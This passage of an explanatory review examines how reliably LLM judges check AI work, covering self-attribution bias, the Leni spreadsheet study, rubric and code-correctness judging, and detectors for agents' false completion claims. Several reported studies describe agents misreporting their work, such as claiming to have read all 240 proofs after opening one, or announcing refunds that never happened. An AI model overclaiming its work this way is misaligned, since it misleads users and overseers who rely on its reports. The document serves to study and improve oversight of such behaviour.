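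The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes a judge less biased toward its own output. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step before the verdict, and least often when they were models trained to reason at length. When Roytburg and colleagues controlled for uncertain judging, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models became more biased. Khullar and colleagues found that letting Claude Sonnet 4 use more hidden reasoning while rating the security of code did not consistently reduce self-attribution bias. These results are compatible because reasoning gives a judge another chance to solve the problem, which helps with uncertainty, but leaves the earlier turn in its context.

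Self-attribution bias is also easy to miss in testing. A team might take patches written by people or other models, insert each one as the judge's previous turn, and compare the judge's scores with test results. In the study, a test like this gave an AUROC of 0.99, but the AUROC was 0.92 when the patches were the judge's own, as they would be in production. The team would overestimate its judge and might choose a cut-off that lets through more bad patches than planned. A fair test uses outputs from the pipeline's own author model, in the same conversational format as in production.

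Khullar and colleagues tested short exchanges, so it is unclear how large the bias becomes in a long agent session. They advise copying the output and any necessary history into a new conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) also supports this. It compares a model that reviews its work twice in the same session with one that receives only the finished output in a fresh session. The repeated review was not clearly better than a single one, but the fresh-session review was better than the repeated one, so the benefit is less likely to come from just looking twice. However, the repeated and fresh-session reviews also used different languages, which could explain part of the gap.

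In code review, a judge in a fresh context may lack requirements from the original conversation, such as a customer's request to keep an old interface. If the program sends only the diff, the judge may reject correct code because the input omits that request. The program can copy the requirements into the new conversation and leave out the author's reasoning, which is more likely to bias the verdict.

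### A different model, and the Leni study

The same model in a fresh context still has the author model's gaps in knowledge. This may be why Greptile found that review by another vendor's model worked better, even though Khullar and colleagues found little leniency in the baseline format. Greptile's models had to find bugs, and a model that doesn't know how a library behaves can make a mistake and then overlook it for the same reason. Uber's review bot also uses a second vendor's model, but such a model helps with this kind of mistake only if it knows the library better.

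The most detailed production evidence on a separate judge comes from Leni, a company that sells an AI business analyst. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, evaluated the system on 400 spreadsheet tasks with known answers. Claude Opus 4.6 edited each workbook. The system then checked the result in four steps:

1. The spreadsheet program LibreOffice recalculated all the formulas.
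2. Separate code read the resulting values back from the file.
3. A small model called Leni-Cell-S, which the company had trained for this job, compared the values with the task and either confirmed the workbook or flagged a problem.
4. If it flagged a problem, Opus attempted a repair and the small model checked again.

The judge therefore saw the output of a calculation that the author model hadn't seen when it wrote the formulas. This goes some way towards an external check, although a model still decided whether the values met the request. The checking step ran on 397 tasks, with these results:

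| Verdict | Workbook correct | Workbook wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 357 | 32 |
| Flagged | 0 | 8 |

The judge caught 8 of the 40 errors (20%) and raised no false alarms. Opus repaired six of the eight. The judge would have been weak as a filter alone, since 91.8% of the workbooks it confirmed were correct, compared with 89.9% of all workbooks before the check. Treated as a two-value score, its verdict has an AUROC of 0.60, though a finer score might have ranked the workbooks better. The check was still useful because it led to repairs without spoiling any correct work, the two quantities that Dastidar's break-even formula compares.

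The step raised the success rate by 1.5 points, to 91.25%. Better prompts and the surrounding software accounted for a much larger gain, from 80.25% to 89.75%, although the 80.25% came from a public leaderboard rather than Leni's own test. The six repaired workbooks mostly had formulas whose values differed from what Opus had assumed, or formatting faults that appeared only after recalculation.

Dastidar then gave the comparison step to Opus, the model that had written the workbooks, and kept the rest of the loop unchanged. The number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. Dastidar argues that the author model tends to rationalize cells it has just written, and that the loop's value comes from an independent, specialized observer.

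There is too little data to establish this. Each condition ran once, and the difference is four tasks out of 400. If both runs had 40 errors to catch, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. The difference is one percentage point, and Dastidar advises treating differences of less than about three points as unresolved.

Dastidar mentions 26 tasks that entered a second round after the agent had changed its output, which is hard to reconcile with only eight flagged workbooks. Dastidar is Leni's founder and chief executive, and nobody outside the company has replicated the study. The company has published its run records, including unfavorable ones, but the trained judge is proprietary.

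Even a larger difference wouldn't show why the small model did better, because Leni-Cell-S hadn't written the workbooks and also had special training in checking them. Dastidar acknowledges that the experiment didn't test a frontier model from another provider as the judge. If that model matched Leni-Cell-S, independence would be the more likely explanation, and if it did no better than Opus, training would be.

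The small model is also not fully independent of Opus, because Leni trained it partly on explanations Opus wrote. An even cheaper fourth condition would have Opus judge in a fresh context, with only the task and the recalculated values. Dastidar doesn't specify whether Opus judged in the conversation where it had edited the workbook, so self-attribution bias could explain part of the fall from six rescues to two. A team can reduce that bias without buying or training another model.

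## Judging whether an agent has finished its task

An agent works in a loop, choosing one step after another. In the simplest design, the loop ends when the agent announces that it has finished. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes an alternative that major agent platforms have begun to offer. The user sets a goal, and after every turn a separate small model reads the conversation and decides whether the agent has reached it. This judge call has to settle a question of fact, such as whether a refund went through, whereas a filter for review comments has to predict what developers care about. A wrong verdict either ends the loop with the task unfinished or sends the agent back to work that was already right.

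A judge can catch an agent's false claim that it has finished a task only if the judge is given evidence of the outcome and uses it. Experiments from 2026 differ mainly in whether these conditions hold.

### How often agents announce success falsely

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on tasks that involved reviewing collections of 100 to 519 files, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. The prompts asked the agents to say what the review had covered. A program searched the log of each run for lines that occur in only one file, and counted a file as opened if even one such line had reached the model. By this lenient measure, the agents left files unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those runs they claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% they didn't mention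 the unopened files. One agent opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. In a further experiment, requiring agents to delegate reading to subagents improved coverage. But in 94% of the reviews that were still incomplete, the agent misled the user about it, up from 81% without subagents. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading because simpler collections hadn't reliably produced false claims, so these rates probably overstate the problem for short tasks.

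Agents make similar announcements when they control robots. In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra operated simulated robot arms in 30 tasks, such as lining up dominoes so that they topple onto a bell. The recorded positions of the objects determined whether each attempt had succeeded. Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed attempts by declaring the task complete, and Codex did so in 70.9% of its own. Since most attempts succeeded, only 26.0% of Claude Code's completion declarations and 21.8% of Codex's were false. These are the base rates of false claims for a judge that checks whether tasks are complete.

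Lei and Lei could confirm only six of ten code fixes that an agent in their own system had announced, though two of the four failures are ambiguous (*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, 2026).

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) uses the term "false success" for a run in which the agent reports that it completed the task but the state of the system contradicts it. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that it has processed a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. Advani studied records of 9,876 complete agent runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers and a program compares the final state of the system with the correct one. The agents failed in 1,730 of these runs. In the airline and retail domains, nearly half of the failures were false successes.

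The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model's reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had. In the telecom domain, where the simulated customer can also inspect the system, only 3% of failures were false successes. That fits the idea that a second observer reduces false claims, but results from one domain can't rule out other explanations.

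### Judges that had the transcript and the answer

Advani then tested whether LLM judges could tell false successes from true ones, using about 300 trajectories. The five judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all released in 2024 or 2025. Each judge worked with five prompts:

- the whole transcript, with a plain question about whether the agent had completed the task
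- the transcript without the agent's closing message
- the transcript with a checklist of five criteria
- the transcript without anything the agent had said, leaving user requests, tool calls and tool results
- the transcript with an instruction to go through it turn by turn.

The 25 combinations had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.64, and many were close to the 0.5 that guessing would give. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best result when it did not see the closing message.

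Advani attributes this to the judges treating confident closing language as evidence of completion. To test this explanation, Advani compared the judges' scores for failed runs where the agent claimed success with their scores for failed runs where it admitted failure. Three judges gave failure scores that were 0.27 to 0.36 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent claimed success, though they should have rated both groups as failures.

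Confident language can't be the whole explanation, though. Removing the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64 and slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's. When everything the agent said was removed, leaving only the tool records, all five judges still did poorly, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.61.

Advani also gave three of the judges the full task specification, including the list of actions that the agent should have taken, by adding it to the plain prompt. Compared with the plain prompt alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 0.576 to 0.632, GPT-4o's rose from 0.488 to 0.529, and Llama's stayed at 0.53. The specification probably helped two of the judges a little, but a judge that matched the expected actions against the recorded ones should have done far better. Advani makes a less fair comparison, between Claude's 0.632 and its best score of 0.640, and concludes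 that judges have the information but fail to use it. If the judges also read Advani's transcript format, which cuts tool results to 300 characters, they were missing some of the evidence, which may partly explain their low scores.

The judges would also do somewhat better in use than these labels suggest. Advani labelled a failed run a false success if its closing message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been" and did not also admit a problem. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them, but the method selects false successes for confident wording without selecting true successes the same way. This particularly disadvantages a judge that relies on confident wording. Such a judge would do better on a stream of all runs, because the agent openly admitted failure in 44% of the failed runs. That would help a team little, since the agent has already reported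 those failures.

Advani repeated the test on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping, where agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they stop. All 1,879 runs in this test had failed, and the judges had to separate those marked "success" from those marked "fail". The best AUROC was 0.54. However, a perfect judge of completion would call every run a failure and score 0.5, so the result is weak evidence of how well the judges recognize completion.

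Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored below 0.5, with 0.37 when it saw only the sequence of calls to the apps and 0.27 when it also had the task and a checklist. These scores mean it tended to rate runs with a false claim as more complete than runs with an honest admission, even though it saw no closing message that could sway it. Advani attributes the error to judges treating long, complex sequences of calls as a sign of success.

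### Counting words instead of calling a judge

Advani also trained much simpler detectors. Each one counts the words and two-word phrases in a transcript and gives more weight to those that are rare across transcripts (TF-IDF). A standard classifier then learns from labeled runs which words accompany false success. On tau2-bench tasks not in the training data, a version built on decision trees reached an AUROC of 0.83. On AppWorld, using the names of the calls instead of words, it reached 0.95. A prediction took 1.19 milliseconds, compared with about four seconds for a judge call.

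The 0.95 is less useful than it sounds because every AppWorld run in the test had failed. The classifier was predicting which flag the agent had set, and a monitoring system could read that flag directly. The 0.83 is for predicting success or failure, but the classifier may partly have relearned the phrases that produced the labels. Advani checked this by training it on transcripts without their closing messages. In a test where training and test runs shared tasks, the AUROC fell only from 0.934 to 0.924, so the classifier can also predict the labels from the earlier parts of a transcript.

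Advani reports that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review. If people review the 10% of runs with the most suspicious scores, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the judge finds 13%. But the reported precision figures show that the two were tested on different mixes of runs. False successes made up about 7% of the classifier's runs and about 45% of the judge's. In the judge's mix, even a perfect detector could find only 22% of the false successes by flagging 10% of runs.

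The 72% also corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.94, which the classifier reached only on tasks it had seen in training. For new tasks and a 7% share in both cases, the bell-curve assumption used earlier for Greptile's target gives about 46% for an AUROC of 0.83 and 21% for 0.64. The classifier still does better, but only by a factor of about two.

The classifier's advantage nearly disappears in a new domain because airline and retail transcripts use different words. The table compares two versions of the classifier under different conditions.

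| Test condition | AUROC, linear classifier | AUROC, decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Runs by a model absent from training | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Tasks absent from training | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| New domain, no labels from it | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| New domain, 50 labeled runs of each kind | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| New domain, 100 labeled runs of each kind | 0.83 | 0.54 |

Labels from the new domain fix the linear version but make the decision trees worse, probably because the trees overfit to the few new examples. To label 50 false successes, a team would have to check around 500 runs, since false successes made up about a tenth of all airline and retail runs. If a program can do that checking by reading the database, the team can run it on every task and needs neither a classifier nor a judge. The classifier makes sense when a person has to check each run. Even then, it can only select runs for review, because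 half of the runs it flagged at the 10% setting were false alarms.

### When the outcome lies outside the transcript

A careful reader could have detected many of the false successes in tau2-bench from the tool records. Park and Choi built a task where reading the records isn't enough to tell whether the agent succeeded. An agent edited a signup page to attract more signups, and a simulator then calculated how many people in a fixed group would sign up, based on whether the page had a clear call to action, its size, the number of signup steps and the length of the text. The simulator ran on a separate network that the agent couldn't reach.

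In each cycle the agent proposed an edit, an evaluator accepted or rejected it, and the system undid rejected edits. Park and Choi compared three evaluators:

- **Self-report** accepted an edit whenever the agent had changed the files and explained why the change should help.
- **The judge** was a separate, stronger model. It read the agent's summary, the full files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt told it to reject by default and warned that decorative additions can reduce signups.
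- **Measurement** accepted an edit only if simulated signups rose.

Each evaluator controlled three runs of six cycles, for 54 cycles in total. The agent described its edit as an improvement in all 54, but signups didn't rise in 56% of them. The pages started with an average of 33 signups.

| Evaluator | Edits accepted, of 18 | Accepted edits that didn't help | Signups at the best point | Signups at the end |
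|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 18 | 56% | 95 | 77 |
| Judge | 9 | 44% | 100 | 87 |
| Measurement | 8 | 0% | 113 | 113 |

Two of these error rates follow from the design. The self-report evaluator accepts everything, so its 56% is the share of the agent's edits that didn't help, and the measurement evaluator cannot accept a harmful edit. Only the judge could have done better or worse. It accepted five of the eight edits that raised signups and four of the ten that didn't, all four of which lowered signups. This is slightly better than guessing, but picking nine of the 18 edits at random would do at least as well about a third of the time.

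The judge's reasons were sensible. It approved a styled banner with a list of benefits, but signups fell by 23 because the page had become heavier. It rejected two rewrites over suspected broken links, but they would have added 15 and 16 signups. The files didn't show how strongly the simulated users reacted to page size or text length.

One self-report run shows how the damage builds up. The agent's first three edits raised signups from 33 to 104 by removing steps and adding a clear call to action. These were the obvious improvements, and the agent's judgment was good enough for them. The next three edits added social proof, an email field and a testimonial, and signups fell to 91.

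Park and Choi chose the simulator's rules, which determined how often plausible edits would fail. They argue that real websites behave similarly, since by some reports about two thirds of the ideas experts favor don't improve the measured result in controlled tests. That supports the direction of the finding, but the 44% depends on this simulator. The study is also a pilot with one unnamed agent model. Its original definition counted an accepted edit as an error only if signups stayed exactly the same, which would have given all three evaluators an error rate of zero. Park and Choi disclose that they widened the definition to include edits that lowered signups, which is clearly more useful.

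An external check can also mislead if it measures the wrong quantity. When the agent removed the email verification step, signups rose by seven, which counted as progress. The judge had rejected the edit because it would only add unverified signups, and many product teams would agree with the judge.

### When the judge can see the outcome

Park and Choi repeated the experiment with a goal that anyone could check by reading the files. The page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text, and progress meant meeting more of these five requirements. The same judge now accepted no useless edits, while self-report still had an error rate of 50%. In an earlier version of this test, the software truncated the judge's input, and 17% of the edits the judge accepted were useless. The errors disappeared once the judge received the complete files,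 the exact changes and its earlier verdicts.

The control task was also easier because its useless edits, such as polishing the wording after the page had met all five requirements, changed nothing that mattered, whereas those in the main task looked like improvements. Still, Park and Choi cite separate support from EvilGenie, a 2025 benchmark of cheating by coding agents. An LLM judge detected cheating very well in that benchmark, and hidden tests added little, because the cheating was obvious from the code.

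Bai and colleagues tested a judge on the robot tasks with current models. They gave GPT-6 Astra, in a fresh context, the task instruction and the last camera images the agent received before declaring success. The judge caught 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims of success and 80.9% of Codex's. It confirmed 95.4% of Claude Code's true claims and 98.7% of Codex's. Treated as a binary score, its verdicts have an AUROC of 0.83 for Claude Code and 0.90 for Codex. If these rates held for all 30 tasks, keeping only the claims the judge confirmed would raise the share of true claims from 74% to 90% for Claude Code and from 78% to 95% for Codex.

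Bai and colleagues kept only 23 of the 30 tasks for this analysis, so the results would not hold for all 30. They left out one task that neither agent solved and six where a final image hardly shows the outcome, such as playing a tune on a xylophone. On those six, the judge rejected many attempts that had succeeded. With the same model and prompt, the judge therefore worked well only when the images showed the outcome.

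For Codex, the judge was the same model that had controlled the robot, so a lack of ability doesn't explain why the agent missed these failures. In one attempt, Codex wrote in its closing message that a domino had fallen over but still declared the task complete. GPT-6 Astra, given the same images in a fresh context, reported that the chain was broken. Self-attribution bias may contribute to this difference, but the judge also had only one question and a few images to consider, while the agent had already worked through a long session. Codex also made 92% of its false claims without looking at the scene again, and Claude Code made 70% of its false claims that way.

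Bai and colleagues also tried checking individual actions instead of the whole task. Automatic checks compared sensor readings with what each grasp or placement should have achieved, and agreed with human labels 89% of the time. Reporting failed actions to Claude Code barely reduced its false claims of success, from 88% of failed attempts to 81%, and its success rate stayed at 73%. A task can also fail when every action succeeds, for example if a robot places each block securely but builds the wrong house.

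### Choosing what the judge reads

The signup experiment and the robot tasks fit the rule that a judge works when its input shows the outcome. The tau2-bench results don't fit, because those judges did poorly even when given the tool records and the expected actions. One possible reason is that they were older models. Another is that they had to find a missing or mistaken action somewhere in a long conversation, while the robot judge looked at a few final images and read nothing the agent had written. No study has varied these factors separately, so it is unknown how well a current model would do on Advani's transcripts.

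Smyth and colleagues measured both conditions, although their agents were looking for defects, not judging completion. An agent reported a planted defect 83% of the time when it had received every line needed to recognize the defect, and 2% of the time when any of those lines were missing. In the other 17% of cases where it had every line, the agent failed to use the evidence, and a follow-up test suggests how this can happen. They gave a model a single file containing a flawed proof and asked it to sign off. In the runs where it approved the proof, it had restated the flawed step in its correct form, apparently recalling the standard argument instead of reading the one in the file.

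For an agent that issues refunds, the most reliable evidence is the refund record. After the agent stops, a program can look up the record and compare the amount with the request, without calling an LLM judge. For a file review, a program can compare the requested files with those in the log, as Smyth and colleagues did. They also used an LLM judge to decide whether each report disclosed the unopened files, which the program had listed for the judge, and whether it identified each planted defect. On disclosure, the judge's single verdicts matched the majority of eight repeated verdicts 97.7% of the time, which measures the judge's consistency rather than its agreement with people.

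A judge is more useful when it takes interpretation to decide whether the result meets the request, as with a spreadsheet or a written report. It should then receive the requirements and the final state, freshly read from the system, and not the agent's closing message. Even with this information, a judge can miss errors. Leni's small judge was given recalculated values and still caught only 8 of 40 faulty workbooks. If the goal is an effect that appears later, such as more signups, the judge can at most confirm that the agent made the change. An A/B test can then measure whether the change worked.

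## When LLM judges agree with human raters and with test results

LLM judges of finished tasks ranged from near guessing to an AUROC of 0.90, and results vary just as widely for other kinds of question. In Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another, and this figure made LLM judges popular. The study's result concerns chat answers, so it is weak evidence of whether a judge can recognize a wrong patch or a useless review comment.

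### Where the 80% figure comes from

Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six chat assistants to the 80 questions of MT-Bench and asked expert raters which of two answers was better. GPT-4 then chose between the same answers. With ties left out, GPT-4 matched a rater's choice 85% of the time, while two raters matched each other 81% of the time. With ties counted as a third possible verdict, the figures were 66% and 63%.

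A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another because a comparison of two raters includes the errors of both. Suppose each pair has one answer that most people prefer, and each rater independently picks it with probability p. Two raters agree when both pick it or both miss it:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement of 81% gives a p of about 0.89, so a judge that always picked the majority's answer would match a single rater about 89% of the time. That is the maximum under this assumption, and GPT-4 was four points below it. The maximum falls when raters disagree more. If two raters agreed on only 70% of pairs, it would be 82%.

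Many of the pairs were also easy to judge, because the assistants ranged from GPT-4 to a small early Llama model. Agreement was about 70% when the two assistants were close in quality and nearly 100% when they were far apart. A filter usually grades several outputs of one model, which resembles the harder case.

Ranking whole systems is easier than judging single outputs. In *CRScore* (Naik, Alenius and colleagues, 2025), two raters used written guidelines to score code reviews from nine systems. A GPT judge ranked the systems almost exactly as the raters did (correlation 0.98). The researchers also built an automatic metric that compares each review with a list of claims and problems found in the code. Its correlation with the raters was 0.95 for ranking systems but 0.54 for individual reviews.

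### Checking written requirements in agent work

Many teams now give an LLM judge a rubric, a list of specific requirements, and ask whether the output meets each one. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on this task with a benchmark called RuVerBench. Each of its 2,458 items pairs one requirement with either a research report or the full record of a coding agent's session. A coding requirement might be that the agent reads a file before editing it.

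Two groups of people independently labeled all the items and agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. The researchers then rechecked the disagreements to settle the final labels. They scored people and judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met requirements accepted and the share of unmet requirements rejected. For a yes-or-no verdict, this equals the AUROC multiplied by 100.

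| | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens (word pieces) | 7,100 | 49,400 |
| Requirements met | 39% | 83% |
| Hired raters | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal raters | 93.6 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |

The best judge was as accurate as the human raters on research reports. On coding sessions, it was more accurate than the internal raters but not the hired ones. The comparison slightly favors people because wherever the internal and hired raters agreed, their answer became the final label. If both groups made the same mistake, a judge that got the item right would be marked wrong.

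A judge that scores 89.4 is good enough to use as a filter, but many of its rejections will be wrong when most requirements are met. Suppose GPT-5.4 is equally accurate on met and unmet requirements. Of 100 requirements in coding sessions, it would accept about 76, and 98% of those would be met, compared with 83% before the check. It would reject the other 24, but more than a third of those would actually be met.

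In most of the wrong verdicts, the judge either accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole requirement or added conditions that the requirement didn't contain. One requirement was that the agent write to the user in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because the user had written in English. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made largely different errors. On average, any two of them shared only 16% of their combined errors on research reports and 21% on coding sessions.

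These scores apply to requirements that people can check from the text. Peng and colleagues removed requirements that depended on subjective preferences or missing information, and those that combined several conditions. About 6% of the original requirements were too ambiguous or impossible to verify.

### Prompt wording and batching

Peng and colleagues used a fifth of the benchmark to test changes to the judge call on six models. A prompt to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding sessions by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A more flexible prompt, which allowed equivalent wording, lowered the scores of five of the six models. The researchers conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt, although Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six, is an exception.

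If this subset kept the full benchmark's proportions, it had only about 29 unmet requirements from coding sessions, spread over four equally weighted categories. Changing the verdict on one unmet requirement would then move the overall score by about two points, so small differences between prompts may come from one or two verdicts.

Batching, or checking several requirements in one call, had a much larger effect. Putting four requirements in a call changed the scores on research reports by between −1.9 and +0.8 points. Every model lost accuracy on coding sessions with four or five requirements per call. Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with two and 31 with four. Peng and colleagues attribute the loss to the judge having to search a long record for scattered evidence on several requirements at once. A team that batches checks on long agent sessions should measure accuracy at the batch size it uses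 in production.

### Code correctness against tests

Test results are a more reliable label than human ratings, but older LLM judges agreed poorly with them. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) asked eight models whether 2,686 functions did what a short description required. Human programmers wrote some of the functions and the models wrote the rest. To make the labels reliable, the researchers discarded 27 problems whose tests would pass an empty or dummy function.

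GPT-4-turbo was the best judge overall, yet its kappa with the test results was only 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. In Java, it accepted 72% of the correct functions and 50% of the wrong ones; in Python, 46% and 35%. It also rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, although all of them passed the tests.

The same judge was far better at catching planted bugs. Crupi and colleagues took 332 functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5 had correctly accepted and inserted a bug into each. Both models rejected at least 88% of the buggy functions. However, GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python functions after the researchers rewrote them without changing their behavior. Some of its success with planted bugs may therefore come from a tendency to reject altered code.

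Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found the opposite pattern of errors. Their judges accepted few buggy solutions but rejected many correct ones, across more than 700 short programming tasks that each had one solution of each kind. The kind of bug probably explains much of the difference. The buggy solutions were mostly correct programs with a small fault, while many of the wrong functions in Crupi and colleagues' study came from a model trying to complete the task. A team that tests its judge only on planted bugs may overestimate how many of its own pipeline's errors the judge will catch.

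Jin and Chen compared three prompts. In the first, they asked the judge only whether the code met the requirement. In the second, they also asked for an explanation, and in the third, they asked for an explanation and a fix if the answer was no. The table shows the share of correct solutions that each judge rejected on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems.

| Judge | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
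|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

Every judge rejected more correct code when asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix than when asked for a verdict alone. Adding only an explanation had mixed effects, though it reduced wrong rejections for Gemini and Mistral. The longer prompts cut the share of buggy solutions that GPT-4o accepted from 2.4% to zero. Its acceptances were therefore very reliable, but its rejections were weak evidence of a bug.

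The prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not affect the verdict. The request for criticism must have changed the verdict in some other way, perhaps by suggesting that the code had a fault. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a judge reasons before answering, as most current models do.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that the five judges gave for wrong rejections under the two longer prompts. In 48%, the judge broadly claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would fail. In another 14%, the judge cited a requirement that the task didn't contain, the same error that Peng and colleagues found in newer models.

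GPT-4o sometimes misidentified the bug even when it was right to reject the code. On HumanEval, its explanations for correct rejections matched the visible symptom in 98% of cases but the type of bug in only 59%. GPT-4o also graded these explanations, so the figures themselves depend on an LLM's judgment. They are still a reason to run the repaired code before relying on a repair based on a judge's explanation.

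### Running the judge's proposed fix

Jin and Chen used the proposed fixes to check the rejections. When a judge rejects a solution and supplies a fix, their filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. What happens next depends on the results:

1. If both versions pass and produce the same outputs, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter accepts the original.
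2. If the original passes and the fix fails, the fix broke working code, and the filter accepts the original.
3. If the original fails and the fix passes, the filter keeps the rejection.
4. If both fail, the extra tests may demand too much. The filter returns to the benchmark's tests and lets the judge try again up to twice, with the failed tests in its prompt. If that settles nothing, the original verdict stands.

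For example, a judge might reject a correct sorting function for supposedly failing on an empty list, and add a special case for empty lists. If both versions return the same results, including for an empty list, the filter overturns the rejection.

The filter cut the rate of wrong rejections from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, averaged over the five judges. The rate fell from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, another set of Python problems, and from 51.0% to 24.0% on the smaller QuixBugs set. The share of buggy solutions accepted rose slightly for most judges, with GPT-4o's rising from zero to 1.8% on HumanEval.

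Most of this gain comes from the benchmark's tests, which a live pipeline may not have. The correct solutions pass those tests, so a program that only ran the tests would have accepted nearly all of the correct code. A team with good tests should run them first. A team without them would have to rely on model-written tests, and misreading the task can put the same mistake in both the code and the tests.

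### Whether a review comment fits the code

A code review comment usually can't be checked by running it, but a judge can compare it with the diff. Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HalluJudge* at the software company Atlassian, using comments from the company's own review bot. They counted a comment as hallucinated if at least one of its claims had no support in the diff. One example is a comment that warns of an attack on a database query when the diff contains no such query.

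Two raters independently labeled 143 comments in three rounds, with kappas between 0.78 and 0.84. Of these comments, 32 were hallucinated. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 then scored each comment from 0 (fully supported by the diff) to 4 (completely unsupported). The best judge was Gemini 3 when prompted to argue both for and against the comment before deciding. Its precision, recall and F1 were all 0.85. A plain prompt with the same scale reached an F1 of 0.82, and adding five examples lowered the F1 to 0.79.

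The recall of 0.85 is probably an average over both classes, not the share of hallucinated comments that the judge caught. With 32 such comments, that share could be 0.84 or 0.88 but not 0.85. If the average weights each class by its size, 0.85 is also the share of correct verdicts, and a judge that approved every comment would reach 0.78. The reported figures would then fit a judge that caught 18 to 23 of the 32 hallucinated comments. Such a judge could still help a bot that often reports problems that don't exist.

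Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also compared the verdicts with developers' reactions to 557 comments in production. They report that 67% of the assessments "are aligned with the developer preference". The 67% is the average of two figures for Gemini 3 with the plain prompt. Developers had liked 69% of the comments it approved, and it approved 65% of the comments developers liked.

Developers had liked 66% of all the comments, so keeping only those the judge approved would have raised that share by only three points. By these figures, the judge approved about 65% of the liked comments and 58% of the disliked ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.54. GPT-5.1 with the longer prompt distinguished liked from disliked comments slightly better, with an AUROC of about 0.56, but approved only 54% of the liked ones.

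A judge can therefore detect some unsupported claims and still be almost no help in predicting which comments developers want. This may be because nits can be completely accurate about the diff, and most of the unwanted comments from Greptile's bot were nits.

### Preferences about code and research

Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues (2026), in *High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning*, appear to show much better agreement on a matter of taste. They gave two models 146 pairs of Java code from before and after refactoring, a change meant to improve code without altering its behavior, and asked which version was clearer and easier to maintain. ChatGPT 5-mini agreed with human reviewers on 91.8% of the pairs and Llama 4 Scout on 82.9%.

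However, the refactored version was always the human choice and always came second in the prompt. A judge that picked the second version without reading either would have scored 100%. A judge's score could therefore reflect good judgment, a preference for the second position, or a preference for code that looks newly cleaned up. The human label is also indirect, because the researchers kept pairs where two reviewers had agreed that the refactoring was correct and treated this as a preference for the new version.

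Amorim and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.73 between the two models, which doesn't follow from their counts. The models gave the same verdict on 115 pairs, or 78.8%. But both chose the refactored version so often that independent verdicts would have matched on 76.6%. Kappa is therefore (0.788 − 0.766) / (1 − 0.766), or about 0.09.

Picking the better of two research ideas is a harder test of taste. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With 92 pairs, a judge that guessed would score at least 60% about one time in 25, and the best of several guessing judges would do so more often. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. These models are far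 more capable in general than GPT-4 was in 2023, so progress on other tasks doesn't guarantee better judgment of research.

### How often judges repeat their verdicts

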